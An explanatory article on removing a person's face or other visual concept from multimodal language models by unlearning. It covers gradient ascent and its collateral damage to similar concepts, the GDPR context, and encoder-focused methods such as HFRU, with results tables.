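# Removing visual concepts from multimodal models with adversarial perturbations and representation editing

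## What removing a visual concept from a multimodal model means

A multimodal language model (MLLM or VLM) takes images as well as text as input, so it can answer a question about a photograph. Because its training data comes largely from the public internet, it can name particular people, cartoon characters or objects in its answers. Removing a visual concept means changing the trained model so that it no longer recognises one of these, the target concept, but still recognises the rest. This is a form of machine unlearning, which tries to remove something from a trained model without the expense of training a new one.

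Researchers first developed machine unlearning for classifiers, models that sort their inputs into fixed categories. They later extended it to models that combine images and text, mostly those that match pictures with text or generate pictures from text. In *Single Image Unlearning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) posed the task for multimodal language models as making a model forget what a person looks like but not who the person is.

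### From photograph to answer

Tilda Marrow, an invented example, is a glaciologist from Aberdeen who presents a television series about Greenland. A user gives a photograph of her on the ice in a red parka to LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model that much of this research uses, and asks, "Who is this?"

The photograph first goes into the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into feature vectors: lists of numbers that describe what each patch of the image contains. LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that its developers trained to match images with captions. A small network called the projector then maps the feature vectors into vectors that the language model can read alongside words. These are visual tokens, a term that also covers the vectors representing an image, or a patch of it, elsewhere in the model. The language model takes in the visual tokens and the question together,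 computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds one to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete. In a notation adapted from Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, with $x$ for the image and $q$ for the question:

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{Projector}(\mathrm{Encoder}(x)),\; q\big)$$

Information about Marrow is spread across this chain rather than stored as a labeled picture. The encoder produces features that distinguish her face, the later parts link those features to her name, and the language model's weights carry facts such as her profession. A text-only question like "What does Tilda Marrow do for a living?" never passes through the encoder or the projector, so an edit confined to the vision encoder cannot change the answer. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose of the edit.

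### Three goals that share a name

Researchers use "unlearning" for at least three different goals, and a method can reach one of them while failing another completely.

The oldest is to delete the influence of certain training examples. Suppose a developer trained the model on a dataset that included forty photographs of Marrow from one website, and now has to take them out. Those forty are the forget set, and all the other data is the retain set. The standard of success is a model retrained on the retain set alone. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey of the field, give a formal version. Write $M_r$ for the retrained model and $M_u$ for the unlearned one. For every set $R$ of possible outcomes, where an outcome covers both the model's parameters and its outputs,

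$$P[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M_u \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training, in unlearning and in the evaluation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other. With both numbers at zero, unlearning is exactly equivalent to retraining.

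This standard is demanding, but it does not require the model to stop recognising Marrow. If other photographs of her stay in the retain set, the retrained model may still name her, and in that case the unlearned model should too. The standard is also hard to apply to a model built from ready-made parts. Huo and colleagues ask that the model behave as if it had never been trained on the relevant images during visual instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train the assembled model on images with questions and answers. But CLIP was trained earlier, and an encoder that had already learned Marrow's face from captioned images could let the model name her even if the later stage contained no picture of her. For most large models, nobody outside the developer can run the comparison because, as Li and colleagues note, the pre-training data is inaccessible.

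The second goal is to stop the model from recognising a person's face while keeping the written facts about that person. *Single Image Unlearning* pursues this goal, and most work on visual concepts has followed it. Huo and colleagues require that the model fails to recognise the target in images, still handles visual questions unrelated to the target, and still answers text-only questions about the target correctly. Li and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving the facts alone: earlier work had already studied how to remove facts from language models, and these facts are stored in the language model and have little to do with training on images.

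Li and colleagues tested how the unmodified model responded to 190 private photographs of people who could not have been in its training data. It tended to produce vague words such as "man" or "woman", or a wrong name such as "John". Since this is roughly how a model responds to unfamiliar faces, such answers are also acceptable after a person has been removed from the model, and they are more natural than a polite refusal.

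The third goal is to delete both, the face and the facts. For Marrow the three goals come out as follows.

| Goal | Photograph of Marrow, "Who is this?" | No photograph, "What does Tilda Marrow do?" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the influence of forty photographs | Whatever a model retrained without them would answer, possibly still "Tilda Marrow" | Whatever the retrained model would answer, most likely "She is a glaciologist" |
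| Stop recognition, keep the facts | "A woman in a red parka", or a wrong guess | "She is a glaciologist" |
| Delete both | "A woman in a red parka", or a wrong guess | No true information, as with an unfamiliar name |

Under all three goals, the model should still describe the parka and the ice. The second and third goals also call for different answers when the user supplies the name with the picture. For example, a user might say that the woman in the photograph is Tilda Marrow and ask for her profession. The model should answer "glaciologist" if it has lost only the ability to recognize her face, but not if it has also lost the facts about her.

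The wording of the question also matters. Papers call a naming question such as "Who is this?" a generative prompt, and a yes/no question such as "Is this Tilda Marrow?" a discriminative prompt. A model that had never seen Marrow would have no basis for answering the yes/no question, and would respond to her picture much as it would to a stranger's. If an edited model answers "no" to every photograph of Marrow but to hardly anyone else's, its features still distinguish her face.

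For the second and third goals, researchers use "forget set" and "retain set" more loosely than in the retraining standard. The forget set is a collection of examples of the target, often gathered long after the original training, and the retain set is a collection of things to keep. The retain set matters most for related concepts, which look like the target or are linked to it in meaning. For Marrow, a related concept might be another presenter with similar hair who also appears on glaciers. Collateral damage is any loss of recognition or skill on something other than the target.

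### Which goal the motives call for

The usual motives are privacy, copyright and harmful content. Sarwar and colleagues give as examples a private face, a copyrighted artwork and a harmful trope. Privacy is the best of these reasons to remove recognition from a model that answers questions. Perhaps a stranger who photographs Marrow on a train should not be able to get her name from the picture. Copyright seems a stronger reason to edit an image generator, which can redraw a protected character, than a model that only names the character in a picture. Removing recognition of a hateful symbol could backfire, because a model that cannot identify the symbol cannot flag it either.

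Papers usually support the privacy motive by citing the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that uses altered images to single out the target, describes it as a right to have one's personal data removed from these models. Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) does not mention trained models. It lets a person have the organisation responsible for their personal data erase it if one of six grounds applies, such as that the data is no longer necessary for its purpose, that the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested, or that the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and information, scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims.

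In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how regulators should apply the GDPR, published an opinion on whether AI models contain personal data. It said that regulators have to judge case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to the opinion, information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and if someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. A model that names Marrow from a snapshot, in reply to a three-word question, seems unlikely to count as anonymous, at least as far as Marrow is concerned.

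Even then, the opinion contains no general duty to unlearn. When a developer has processed data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The opinion lists unlearning among the safeguards a developer may add to strengthen its case that its interests outweigh those of the people in the data. The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if the developer can demonstrate that it involves no personal data, but the EDPB warns that merely asserting this is not enough.

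In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which lists pictures as an example of data that directly identifies a person. According to the draft, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. Its only passage on unlearning covers special categories of data, such as health or political opinion, that a developer has scraped unintentionally. If such data appears in a model's answers, the developer should immediately block it, for example with output filters, which screen answers before the user sees them. In the longer term the developer should consider unlearning. The draft adds that an algorithm that can "guarantee deletion of specific data" might one day replace filters or retraining. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

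In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs found the reliance on filters unconvincing. It argued that filters keep the data out of the model's answers but leave it in the weights, so the interference with the person's rights continues. A search engine can verifiably remove a result for one individual on request, but a trained model has no comparable mechanism. This objection is fair and applies equally to any unlearning method that works like a filter built into the weights. If the model stops naming Marrow in a test, that is evidence about its answers but doesn't guarantee that the data has been deleted.

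The task that researchers have set themselves also does not match the law. Written facts about Marrow are personal data, just as her photograph is, so a method that deliberately keeps them meets at most part of an erasure request. The third goal would be closer to what Article 17 describes. The choice of test subjects adds to the mismatch. Li and colleagues use Donald Trump as their running example, and Chen and colleagues also test on well-known public figures, because nobody can measure the forgetting of a face that the model never recognised. But the exception for freedom of expression and information is likely to be strongest for these people, and the private individuals with the better claim to erasure are mostly missing from the experiments.

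### How training makes a model forget

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. Each example in the forget set $D_f$ consists of an image $x$, a question $q$ and the correct answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_S$. The usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,q,y)\in D_f}\;\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_\theta\,(y_s \mid x, q, y_{<s}),$$

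where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<s}$ for the part of the answer before token $s$. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Training normally moves $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ down the slope of this loss. Gradient ascent moves it up:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_f(\theta), \qquad \text{which is the same as minimising } \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_f(\theta).$$

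Gradient ascent on this loss has no natural stopping point. If the name were a single token with probability 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. At 0.01 it is 4.6, at 0.0001 it is 9.2, and it rises without limit. The push on the name's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is weakest at the start and close to its maximum once the probability is near zero. The loss also includes no target for what the model should answer instead. Li and colleagues report that gradient ascent on language models often leaves them producing blank output or repeating one token.

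An obvious fix is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set, $\mathcal{L}_r$, and minimise $-\mathcal{L}_f + \mathcal{L}_r$. Huo and colleagues object that the two terms conflict and make training unstable. Another fix penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the edited model and the original. Li and colleagues point out that this can undo the forgetting, because the original model assigns a high probability to the name that training is meant to suppress.

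*Single Image Unlearning* trains the model with ordinary gradient descent instead of ascent. Li and colleagues build the training examples from one picture of the target. The examples attach a false name to the face, give the real name a made-up appearance, restate a true fact about the person and cover some unrelated concepts. Training also includes a KL penalty that skips the tokens of the false name and ignores the probability of the real one. The method uses a single image because nobody is likely to have as much material on one face as an earlier project used to make a language model forget Harry Potter, which was over three million tokens of text. The false name may conflict with the EDPB's 2026 draft, which extends the GDPR's accuracy principle to personal data in a model's output. A model that confidently calls Marrow by someone else's name does not obviously comply.

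Researchers rarely retrain all the parameters for this. They commonly use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a small trainable product to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has as many rows as $W_0$ but only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W_0$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Chen and colleagues put such adapters into the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5 with $r = \alpha = 32$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 1,048,576 to 65,536, or one sixteenth as many. But while the adapter is kept separate, anyone who has the files can remove it and recover the original model, with Marrow still in it.

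Gradient ascent and *Single Image Unlearning* are output-level methods because their loss depends only on the words the model produces. Training changes whatever internal features help change those words and may leave the rest as they were. In principle, the encoder could still produce features that identify Marrow while the later layers learn not to turn them into her name. Representation-level unlearning targets the features themselves. It uses a training loss, or a direct calculation without training, to move the target's feature vectors, for instance by removing the component that distinguishes Marrow from other people. Such methods often need an anchor, which is a concept or an average of retained features used as a fixed reference during unlearning.

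Where a method measures its loss and which weights it changes are separate choices, though papers do not always distinguish them. AUVIC measures its loss on the model's predictions but trains only the vision encoder. It computes the loss on images with an adversarial perturbation (a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that strongly changes the model's response). The encoder's features therefore have to change, but only enough to change the model's words.

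## Why forgetting one concept damages similar ones

Using gradient ascent to unlearn one person can make a multimodal model forget other people too. Chen and colleagues measured this before they designed AUVIC, using 30 images of each of eight concepts, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Boris Johnson, Taylor Swift and Hello Kitty. For each concept, they started from the original LLaVA-1.5, used gradient ascent to unlearn that concept alone, and tested the resulting model on all eight. They recorded a forgetting rate for each tested concept, which is the share of its 30 images that the model failed to name correctly.

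The results form an eight-by-eight matrix, with a row for each concept unlearned and a column for each concept tested. Ideally, unlearning would affect only the diagonal, where the two concepts are the same. Unlearning Trump cut recall of Trump (the share of images that the model names correctly) from 93% to 3%, but it also left recall of Biden at 11% and Johnson at 23%. Recall of Taylor Swift stayed high, and Hello Kitty was largely unaffected. When shown a photograph of Trump and Biden together, the original model named both men. After gradient ascent, it described one as probably a musician and the other as a politician or businessman.

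Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to visual similarity, but they judged similarity by eye. Trump, Biden and Johnson are older men in suits who have also led governments and appeared in the same news stories. The matrix cannot separate visual similarity from similarity in meaning.

In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn Joe Biden, then plotted its accuracy on other concepts against the cosine similarity between each concept's CLIP features and Biden's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, and the paper describes a "smooth gradient" across the space of concepts. The plot has one target and seven other concepts: Hello Kitty, Picasso, Mario, the Hulk, Vladimir Putin, Trump and Nancy Pelosi. The concepts similar to Biden are the politicians, so a model that had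 simply become worse at naming politicians would produce much the same plot.

The paper's larger tests fit the smooth gradient less well. For each target, Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 list directly related concepts, and kept those that the original model could recognise at least half the time. These are some of the results for plain gradient ascent on the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters:

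| Target | Model size | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 7B | 97.0% → 11.1% | 93.1% → 18.8% |
| Donald Trump | 13B | 98.0% → 12.4% | 91.9% → 86.0% |
| Joe Biden | 7B | 88.0% → 8.0% | 98.5% → 68.5% |
| Joe Biden | 13B | 94.0% → 8.0% | 99.5% → 46.1% |
| Harry Potter | 7B | 93.3% → 0% | 97.9% → 24.6% |
| Schnauzer | 7B | 38.0% → 0% | 82.1% → 63.7% |

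The first row agrees well with AUVIC's experiment. But the larger model forgot Trump almost as thoroughly and lost only six points on the related people, while for Biden the larger model did worse. Both sizes use the same CLIP encoder, so Trump looks exactly as similar to Mike Pence in one as in the other. Whatever made the difference must lie in the rest of the model or in how training changed it. The last two rows are also awkward for a purely visual explanation. The schnauzer's related concepts are other dog breeds, which look rather alike, whereas Harry Potter's include Quidditch, a sport, and yet Harry Potter's suffered far more. (The model was bad at recognising schnauzers to begin with, so it had less to unlearn.)

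### A derivation with dot products

A very simple model is enough to show why similar concepts suffer at all. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of picture $x$, and suppose that the model's score for naming the person in it correctly is a dot product with one set of weights $w$, used for everybody:

$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A gradient ascent step on a picture $x_t$ of the target has to lower $s(x_t)$. The gradient of $s(x_t)$ with respect to $w$ is just $\phi(x_t)$, so the step subtracts a multiple $a$ of the target's own features from the weights:

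$$w' = w - a\,\phi(x_t)$$

For a picture $x_j$ of someone else, the score then changes by

$$s'(x_j) - s(x_j) = -a\,\phi(x_t)\cdot\phi(x_j) = -a\,\|\phi(x_t)\|\,\|\phi(x_j)\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two feature vectors. The training never used $x_j$, but its score falls anyway, in proportion to the similarity.

In this example the target is Tilda Marrow, the invented glaciologist. All feature vectors have length 1, and hers has a cosine of 0.7 with a second glacier presenter's and 0.4 with a footballer's. All three people start with a score of 2, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into an 88% probability of being recognised. If training continues until the subtracted multiple $a$ reaches 4, Marrow's score falls by 4, to −2, and her probability falls to 12%. The second presenter's score falls by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, to −0.8, which gives 31%, so the presenter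 is now more likely to go unrecognised than not, despite having nothing to do with the request. The footballer's score falls by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, to 0.4, which gives 60%.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, taking any number of gradient ascent steps on one deleted example mainly harms retained examples close to it in representation space.

### What the linear picture leaves out

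The footballer's result suggests that the simple model predicts too much damage. Hello Kitty's cosine similarity with Biden is near the bottom of the plotted range of about 0.4 to 0.7, yet the formula predicts that its score should fall by more than half as much as Pelosi's.

One explanation is that a confident model's score can fall further before its answers change. If the footballer had started with a score of 4, the same fall of 1.6 would have left the probability at 92%. Another is that raw cosines include what all pictures have in common. If a shared component adds 0.4 to the cosine of every pair of concepts, and the model doesn't use it for anything in particular, only the remainder matters. Removing that component takes the footballer's cosine from 0.4 to 0, and the presenter's from 0.7 to (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

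The more serious simplification is the single set of weights. Suppose instead that a shared matrix $W$ transforms the features and that each name $k$ has its own vector $u_k$, so that the score of name $k$ is $u_k \cdot W\phi(x)$. A step on $W$ that lowers the target's score on her own picture changes another person's score, on that person's own picture, by

$$-a\,(u_t\cdot u_j)\,\big(\phi(x_t)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big),$$

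ignoring the competition between names. Two similarities now multiply, one between the pictures and one between the names. If the name vectors were at right angles, forgetting Trump would not lower Biden's score at all, however alike the two men looked. This may be part of the reason why Harry Potter's relatives fared so badly.

The training answers for similar concepts also overlap. Li, Zhang and colleagues train on whole sentences, such as one stating that the character shown is Donald Trump. Gradient ascent makes every word of the sentence less likely, including the words that would introduce anybody's name. Some of their examples look like this kind of damage. After unlearning Trump, the model described Putin as "possibly a president or a leader of a country" and responded that it could not give a name, so it still had a good deal of information about him but had become less likely to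 name him. Other examples look more like confused identities. After unlearning Taylor Swift, the model identified Selena Gomez as Jennifer Lopez. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a broader failure on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where an untargeted forgetting signal collapses the visual and language mechanisms that the model needs for everything else.

In a deep network, gradients take the place of features. For a small ascent step of size $\eta$ on the target's loss $\mathcal{L}_t$, the loss on another example changes by approximately

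$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j.$$

In the linear model, each example's gradient is a multiple of its features, so this reduces to the earlier result. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) analyzes the reverse effect, in which a descent step that improves a retained example also restores the forgotten one if their gradients point the same way.

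How much gradients overlap depends on training as well as on the concepts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares image classifiers before and after grokking, an improvement in generalisation that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. Before grokking, the cosine between the gradients of forget and retain examples was 0.990 in one network and 0.999 in another. Afterwards, the values were between about 0.43 and 0.52. The paper calls these later gradients orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, not 90. The drop is still large, and it could help explain the contrast between the two sizes of LLaVA.

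Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem connecting gradients to visual similarity, but it is weaker evidence than the plot. In the theorem, the first-order change in a related concept is proportional to its cosine with the target. The proof assumes that the overlap between the two concepts' gradients is approximately proportional to that cosine, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. The constant in the result also contains the distance the related concept has already drifted from the original model, which is zero when training starts.

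All these formulas describe either one small step or a model that stays linear. Real unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps for their method, which adds protection for related concepts. Accuracy on those concepts was 98.5% after 5 steps, 72.1% after 15 and 0.5% after 30. Accuracy on the target was 12% after 15 steps. A comparison between two methods can therefore depend heavily on when each one stopped.

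### What a retain set changes

Most practical methods also train on a retain set, and this changes which similarities matter. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked this out exactly for linear regression. With plain gradient ascent, the effect on other outputs depends on ordinary dot products between features. When training combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, the relevant quantity for a target $t$ and another example $j$ becomes

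$$\phi(x_j)^{\top} H_r^{-1}\, \phi(x_t),$$

where the matrix $H_r$ records how strongly the retained data constrain each direction in feature space. Its inverse shrinks the directions that the retained data cover well.

Suppose the second presenter's features are (1, 0) and Marrow's are (0.7, 0.71), so their cosine is again 0.7. If the retained data constrain the first direction ten times as strongly as the second, the product falls from 0.7 to 0.07, while Marrow's product with herself falls only from 1 to about 0.56. The presenter's output now moves one eighth as far as Marrow's instead of seven tenths, with both distances measured from the outputs of a model retrained without Marrow. A good retain set for Marrow would therefore contain people who share her features, and many pictures of kitchens would help little.

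Zhao and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models only by approximating them as linear near the retrained model. The same matrix also determines how the outputs of an exactly retrained model differ from those of the original. Some change in related concepts is therefore correct if the goal is to delete the influence of training data. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of the term "machine unlearning", makes the general argument that if the forgotten data contributed to some ability, a model equivalent to a retrained one must lose that ability too. This is right, but it does little to justify the results above. A model retrained without Trump would still have seen all the photographs of Biden, and there is no reason to expect it to recognise Biden only 11% of the time.

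### Is some damage unavoidable?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method could entirely avoid damage to similar concepts. They study text-to-image models, where the task might be to stop a model from drawing horses while it still draws donkeys. They record the activations (internal vectors) that prompts produce at one layer. A concept's region is the set of activations from prompts that lead to a picture of it, extended by a small radius $\rho$. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction, by volume, of the region of the concept being removed that overlaps with other concepts' regions.

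Two more numbers describe the edited model. For every possible prompt, the probability of drawing the target is at most $\varepsilon$. And $\gamma$ is a bound on how far the edit moves activations, averaged over prompts for other concepts. The theorem is

$$\gamma \;\geq\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. The proof begins with a prompt that used to produce a horse with probability 1 and may now do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By the limit $L$, its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Prompts for other concepts that fall within the horse's region must move at least as far, and if a fraction $\kappa$ of them do fall there, the average movement is at least $\kappa$ times that distance. Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the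 target's activations must move by about 5.5, and the average for other concepts must be at least 4.9 for dogs ($\kappa$ estimated at 0.89) and 1.5 for castles (0.27). With any overlap at all, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible.

The main text lists two assumptions: the smoothness condition behind $L$, and a minimum distance that any successful erasure must move the target's activations. The proof in the appendix also assumes that a random prompt for a non-target concept lands in the overlap with probability at least $\kappa$. This seems to be false in the paper's own setting. $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, and it need not match the share of other prompts that land there. The experiments use 65 concepts, of which 7 count as neighbours of the horse, and Wang and colleagues say that overlap with the rest is negligible. Even if every prompt about a neighbour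 landed in the overlap, only about 11% of non-target prompts (7 of 64 concepts) would do so, and the proof needs 81%. A version of the theorem that averages over neighbours alone might hold.

The smoothness condition also sets only an upper limit on how much a picture can change when activations move a given distance. It doesn't guarantee any change, so an edit could in principle move the donkey's activations a long way and the model could still draw donkeys well.

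The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, up to a point. On average across five targets, none of the thirteen unlearning methods tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4 both suppressed more than 90% of direct requests for the target and kept more than 80% of the original accuracy on similar concepts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came fairly close, suppressing 94.2% of requests and keeping 76.4% of the accuracy. STEREO, which trains against prompts designed to bring the target back, suppressed 99.8% but kept only 18.0%. The accuracy STEREO kept also fell steadily, from 32.0% for castles to 1.8% for dogs, as the estimated overlap rose.

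The neighbours of "dog" in this test are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that has successfully forgotten dogs should not be able to draw a labrador, so most of the damage measured here is the intended result of the erasure. The neighbours of "horse" likewise include mare, stallion and foal. Those of "castle" are mostly other kinds of building, such as palace and cathedral, and "castle" is also the target with the lowest overlap and the least damage. At least part of the trend must therefore come from how many of the neighbours are examples of the target. When Wang and colleagues added five more targets and tested four methods on them, the correlations were all negative but ranged from −0.2 to −0.7, and none was individually significant. The overlap estimate for "castle" is also unstable, at 0.27 halfway through the drawing process and 0.77 at an earlier step.

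Wang and colleagues list identities among the things they did not test, and the theorem does not transfer directly to models that recognise people. If photographs of two people produced practically the same features, the original model could not have distinguished them. LLaVA-1.5-7B named Trump in 97% of test images and his related concepts in 93%, so their regions must be largely separate by the stage where the model produces a name. Simply replacing "Donald Trump" with "a man" in the output would even avoid any collateral damage on naming questions. A strict limit would have to concern a stronger goal, such as preventing anyone from inferring from the encoder's features that the man is Trump. Those features also describe hair, age and face shape, and the model needs them for everyone else. Some trade-off looks very likely for that goal, though this theorem does not establish its size.

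### How damage varies from concept to concept

The most thorough measurements of collateral damage also come from image generation. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) call this damage interference and measure it between every pair of concepts in a set. No concept in a set may contain another, so "dog" and "labrador" could not both appear. They tested three unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three sets of 100 concepts each (well-known people, dog breeds and scenes), training 900 unlearned models and generating 360,000 images. For each pair, they recorded how much less closely the images matched their prompts, along with other measures of change.

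Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested whether four measures of similarity, based on text, images, the model's activations and shared attributes, could predict interference. None predicted it well across all sets and methods. One of the clearer relationships, for scenes forgotten with SPARE, had a correlation of −0.278 over 9,900 pairs, which accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Even so, the scene most similar to the target was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, against about 5 expected by chance.

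These findings are compatible. Most of the 99 other concepts are far from the target and hardly change, so a correlation over all pairs mostly compares small differences between distant concepts. Similarity helps predict which concepts are most at risk but barely helps rank the rest. Experiments such as AUVIC's make the relationship look more regular than it is because they test a few near neighbours and a distant concept, a cartoon cat.

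Results vary a lot between concepts and methods. Unlearning the giant schnauzer with one method did the most damage to the four most similar breeds, and it damaged two of them, the Russian black terrier and the bouvier des Flandres, more than the schnauzer itself. Unlearning an indoor ice rink damaged a boxing ring more than some scenes that were more similar to the rink. With MUNBa, a method that treats forgetting and retention as a bargaining game, the damage was much greater overall, and similarity predicted it barely better than chance.

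Some of the disorder is probably noise. A programming mistake gave the images of people and scenes different random seeds before and after unlearning, so they would have differed even without an edit. The mistake cannot explain all of the disorder, because the dog breeds had the correct seeds and similarity still predicted the most damaged concepts less often than it did for scenes. The paper also reports "constructive interference", in which concepts similar to the target improve, for 2.7% of the concepts. With four similarity measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about that many.

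The clearest result came from a small follow-up experiment in which Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to unlearn a football field with different retain sets. They measured the change in each picture's CLIP score, which rates how well the picture matches its prompt. With only non-sporting scenes in the retain set, the score for an indoor basketball court fell by 15.5 points, slightly more than the football field's 14.6. With only sporting scenes, the basketball court's score fell by 0.1 points and the football field's by 15.2. Zhao and colleagues' formula would lead us to expect this pattern. However, the sporting retain set included the basketball court itself, so the experiment does not show whether retaining similar scenes would protect a scene that was not in the set.

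## Which part of the model is changed

An unlearning method can change all of the model's weights, only those in the vision encoder, only those in the language model, or a smaller set selected by a calculation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder has about 300 million parameters and the language model nearly 7 billion, so editing only the encoder leaves over 95% of the model unchanged. This is appealing for someone who wants to remove Tilda Marrow's face but keep the facts about her, because the model doesn't use the encoder to answer text-only questions.

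### The argument for the encoder

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, argue for a different reason that unlearning should change only the encoder. If training only teaches the language model to avoid the words "Tilda Marrow", the encoder still distinguishes her face. When a user asks "Is this Tilda Marrow?", the question supplies the name, so the model only has to match it with the features and answer "yes", which it was never trained to avoid. Jia and colleagues call this superficial forgetting.

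The encoder also processes the photograph separately from the question, so it produces the same features for naming questions and yes/no questions. The model could still fail the naming questions but answer the yes/no questions correctly, because the unchanged language model may need less information to confirm a name than to come up with one.

### How HFRU trains the encoder

Jia and colleagues' method, HFRU, has two stages. Their main tests use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model, and keep its language model frozen throughout.

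The first stage teaches the encoder wrong associations. The original model describes each picture in the forget set, and a program swaps the keywords, so that a caption about a dog with a light-coloured coat becomes one about a rabbit with a light-coloured coat. For faces, the program replaces the person's name with the name of someone in the retain set. Ordinary training on this altered text, mixed with unaltered examples from the retain set, adjusts the encoder until the frozen language model produces the wrong word for the picture.

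The second stage is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces five answers to the same picture and question, and each answer $y$ earns a reward. For pictures in the forget set, the reward is

$$R(y) = -\lambda_1\, n(y) + \lambda_2\, h(y),$$

where $n(y)$ counts the uses of the target's name or a synonym, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains a broader term and 0 otherwise. For dogs and elephants the broader term is "animal". For faces it is the word "sorry", so in practice HFRU rewards a refusal. For pictures in the retain set, the reward is 1 if the answer contains a name from the retain list and 0 if it doesn't.

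GRPO then compares each reward $r_j$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_j$ more likely and the others less likely, while a KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference version. In the face experiments, $\lambda_1$ is 0.6 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.5. For example, the model might give five answers for a photograph of the football manager Alex Ferguson, of which two name Ferguson, two name somebody else and one begins with "I'm sorry". The rewards are then −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.42. This makes $A_j$ about −1.1 for the right name, 0.3 for a wrong name and 1.5 for the refusal. Wrong names become more likely at first because their reward is above the average. Once the model has stopped naming Ferguson, their reward is below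 the average, and training replaces them with refusals.

### Results on ten faces

Jia and colleagues took 500 pictures of each of ten public figures from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and set aside a fifth for testing. They aimed to remove Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne from the model while keeping the other seven, including Arsène Wenger, Benedict Cumberbatch and Viktor Orbán.

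In the table below, forgetting is the percentage of pictures of the three forgotten people for which the model did not give the name, or did not answer "yes". Retention is the percentage of pictures of the other seven people for which it gave the name or answered "yes". The last column is the percentage of answers about forgotten people that confidently gave one wrong name, as judged by a separate language model.

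| Training | Naming: forgetting | Naming: retention | Yes/no: forgetting | Yes/no: retention | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.33 | 80.57 | 1.33 | 99.29 | 3.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0 | 5.33 | 97.29 | 0 |
| HFRU, stage one only | 99.67 | 90.71 | 91.67 | 75.14 | 86.67 |
| HFRU, stage two only | 99.67 | 99.43 | 50.33 | 99.86 | 0 |
| HFRU, both stages | 99.67 | 99.71 | 96.33 | 99.29 | 1.34 |
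| Both stages, no penalty for the name | 99.67 | 99.57 | 51.00 | 99.71 | 2.00 |
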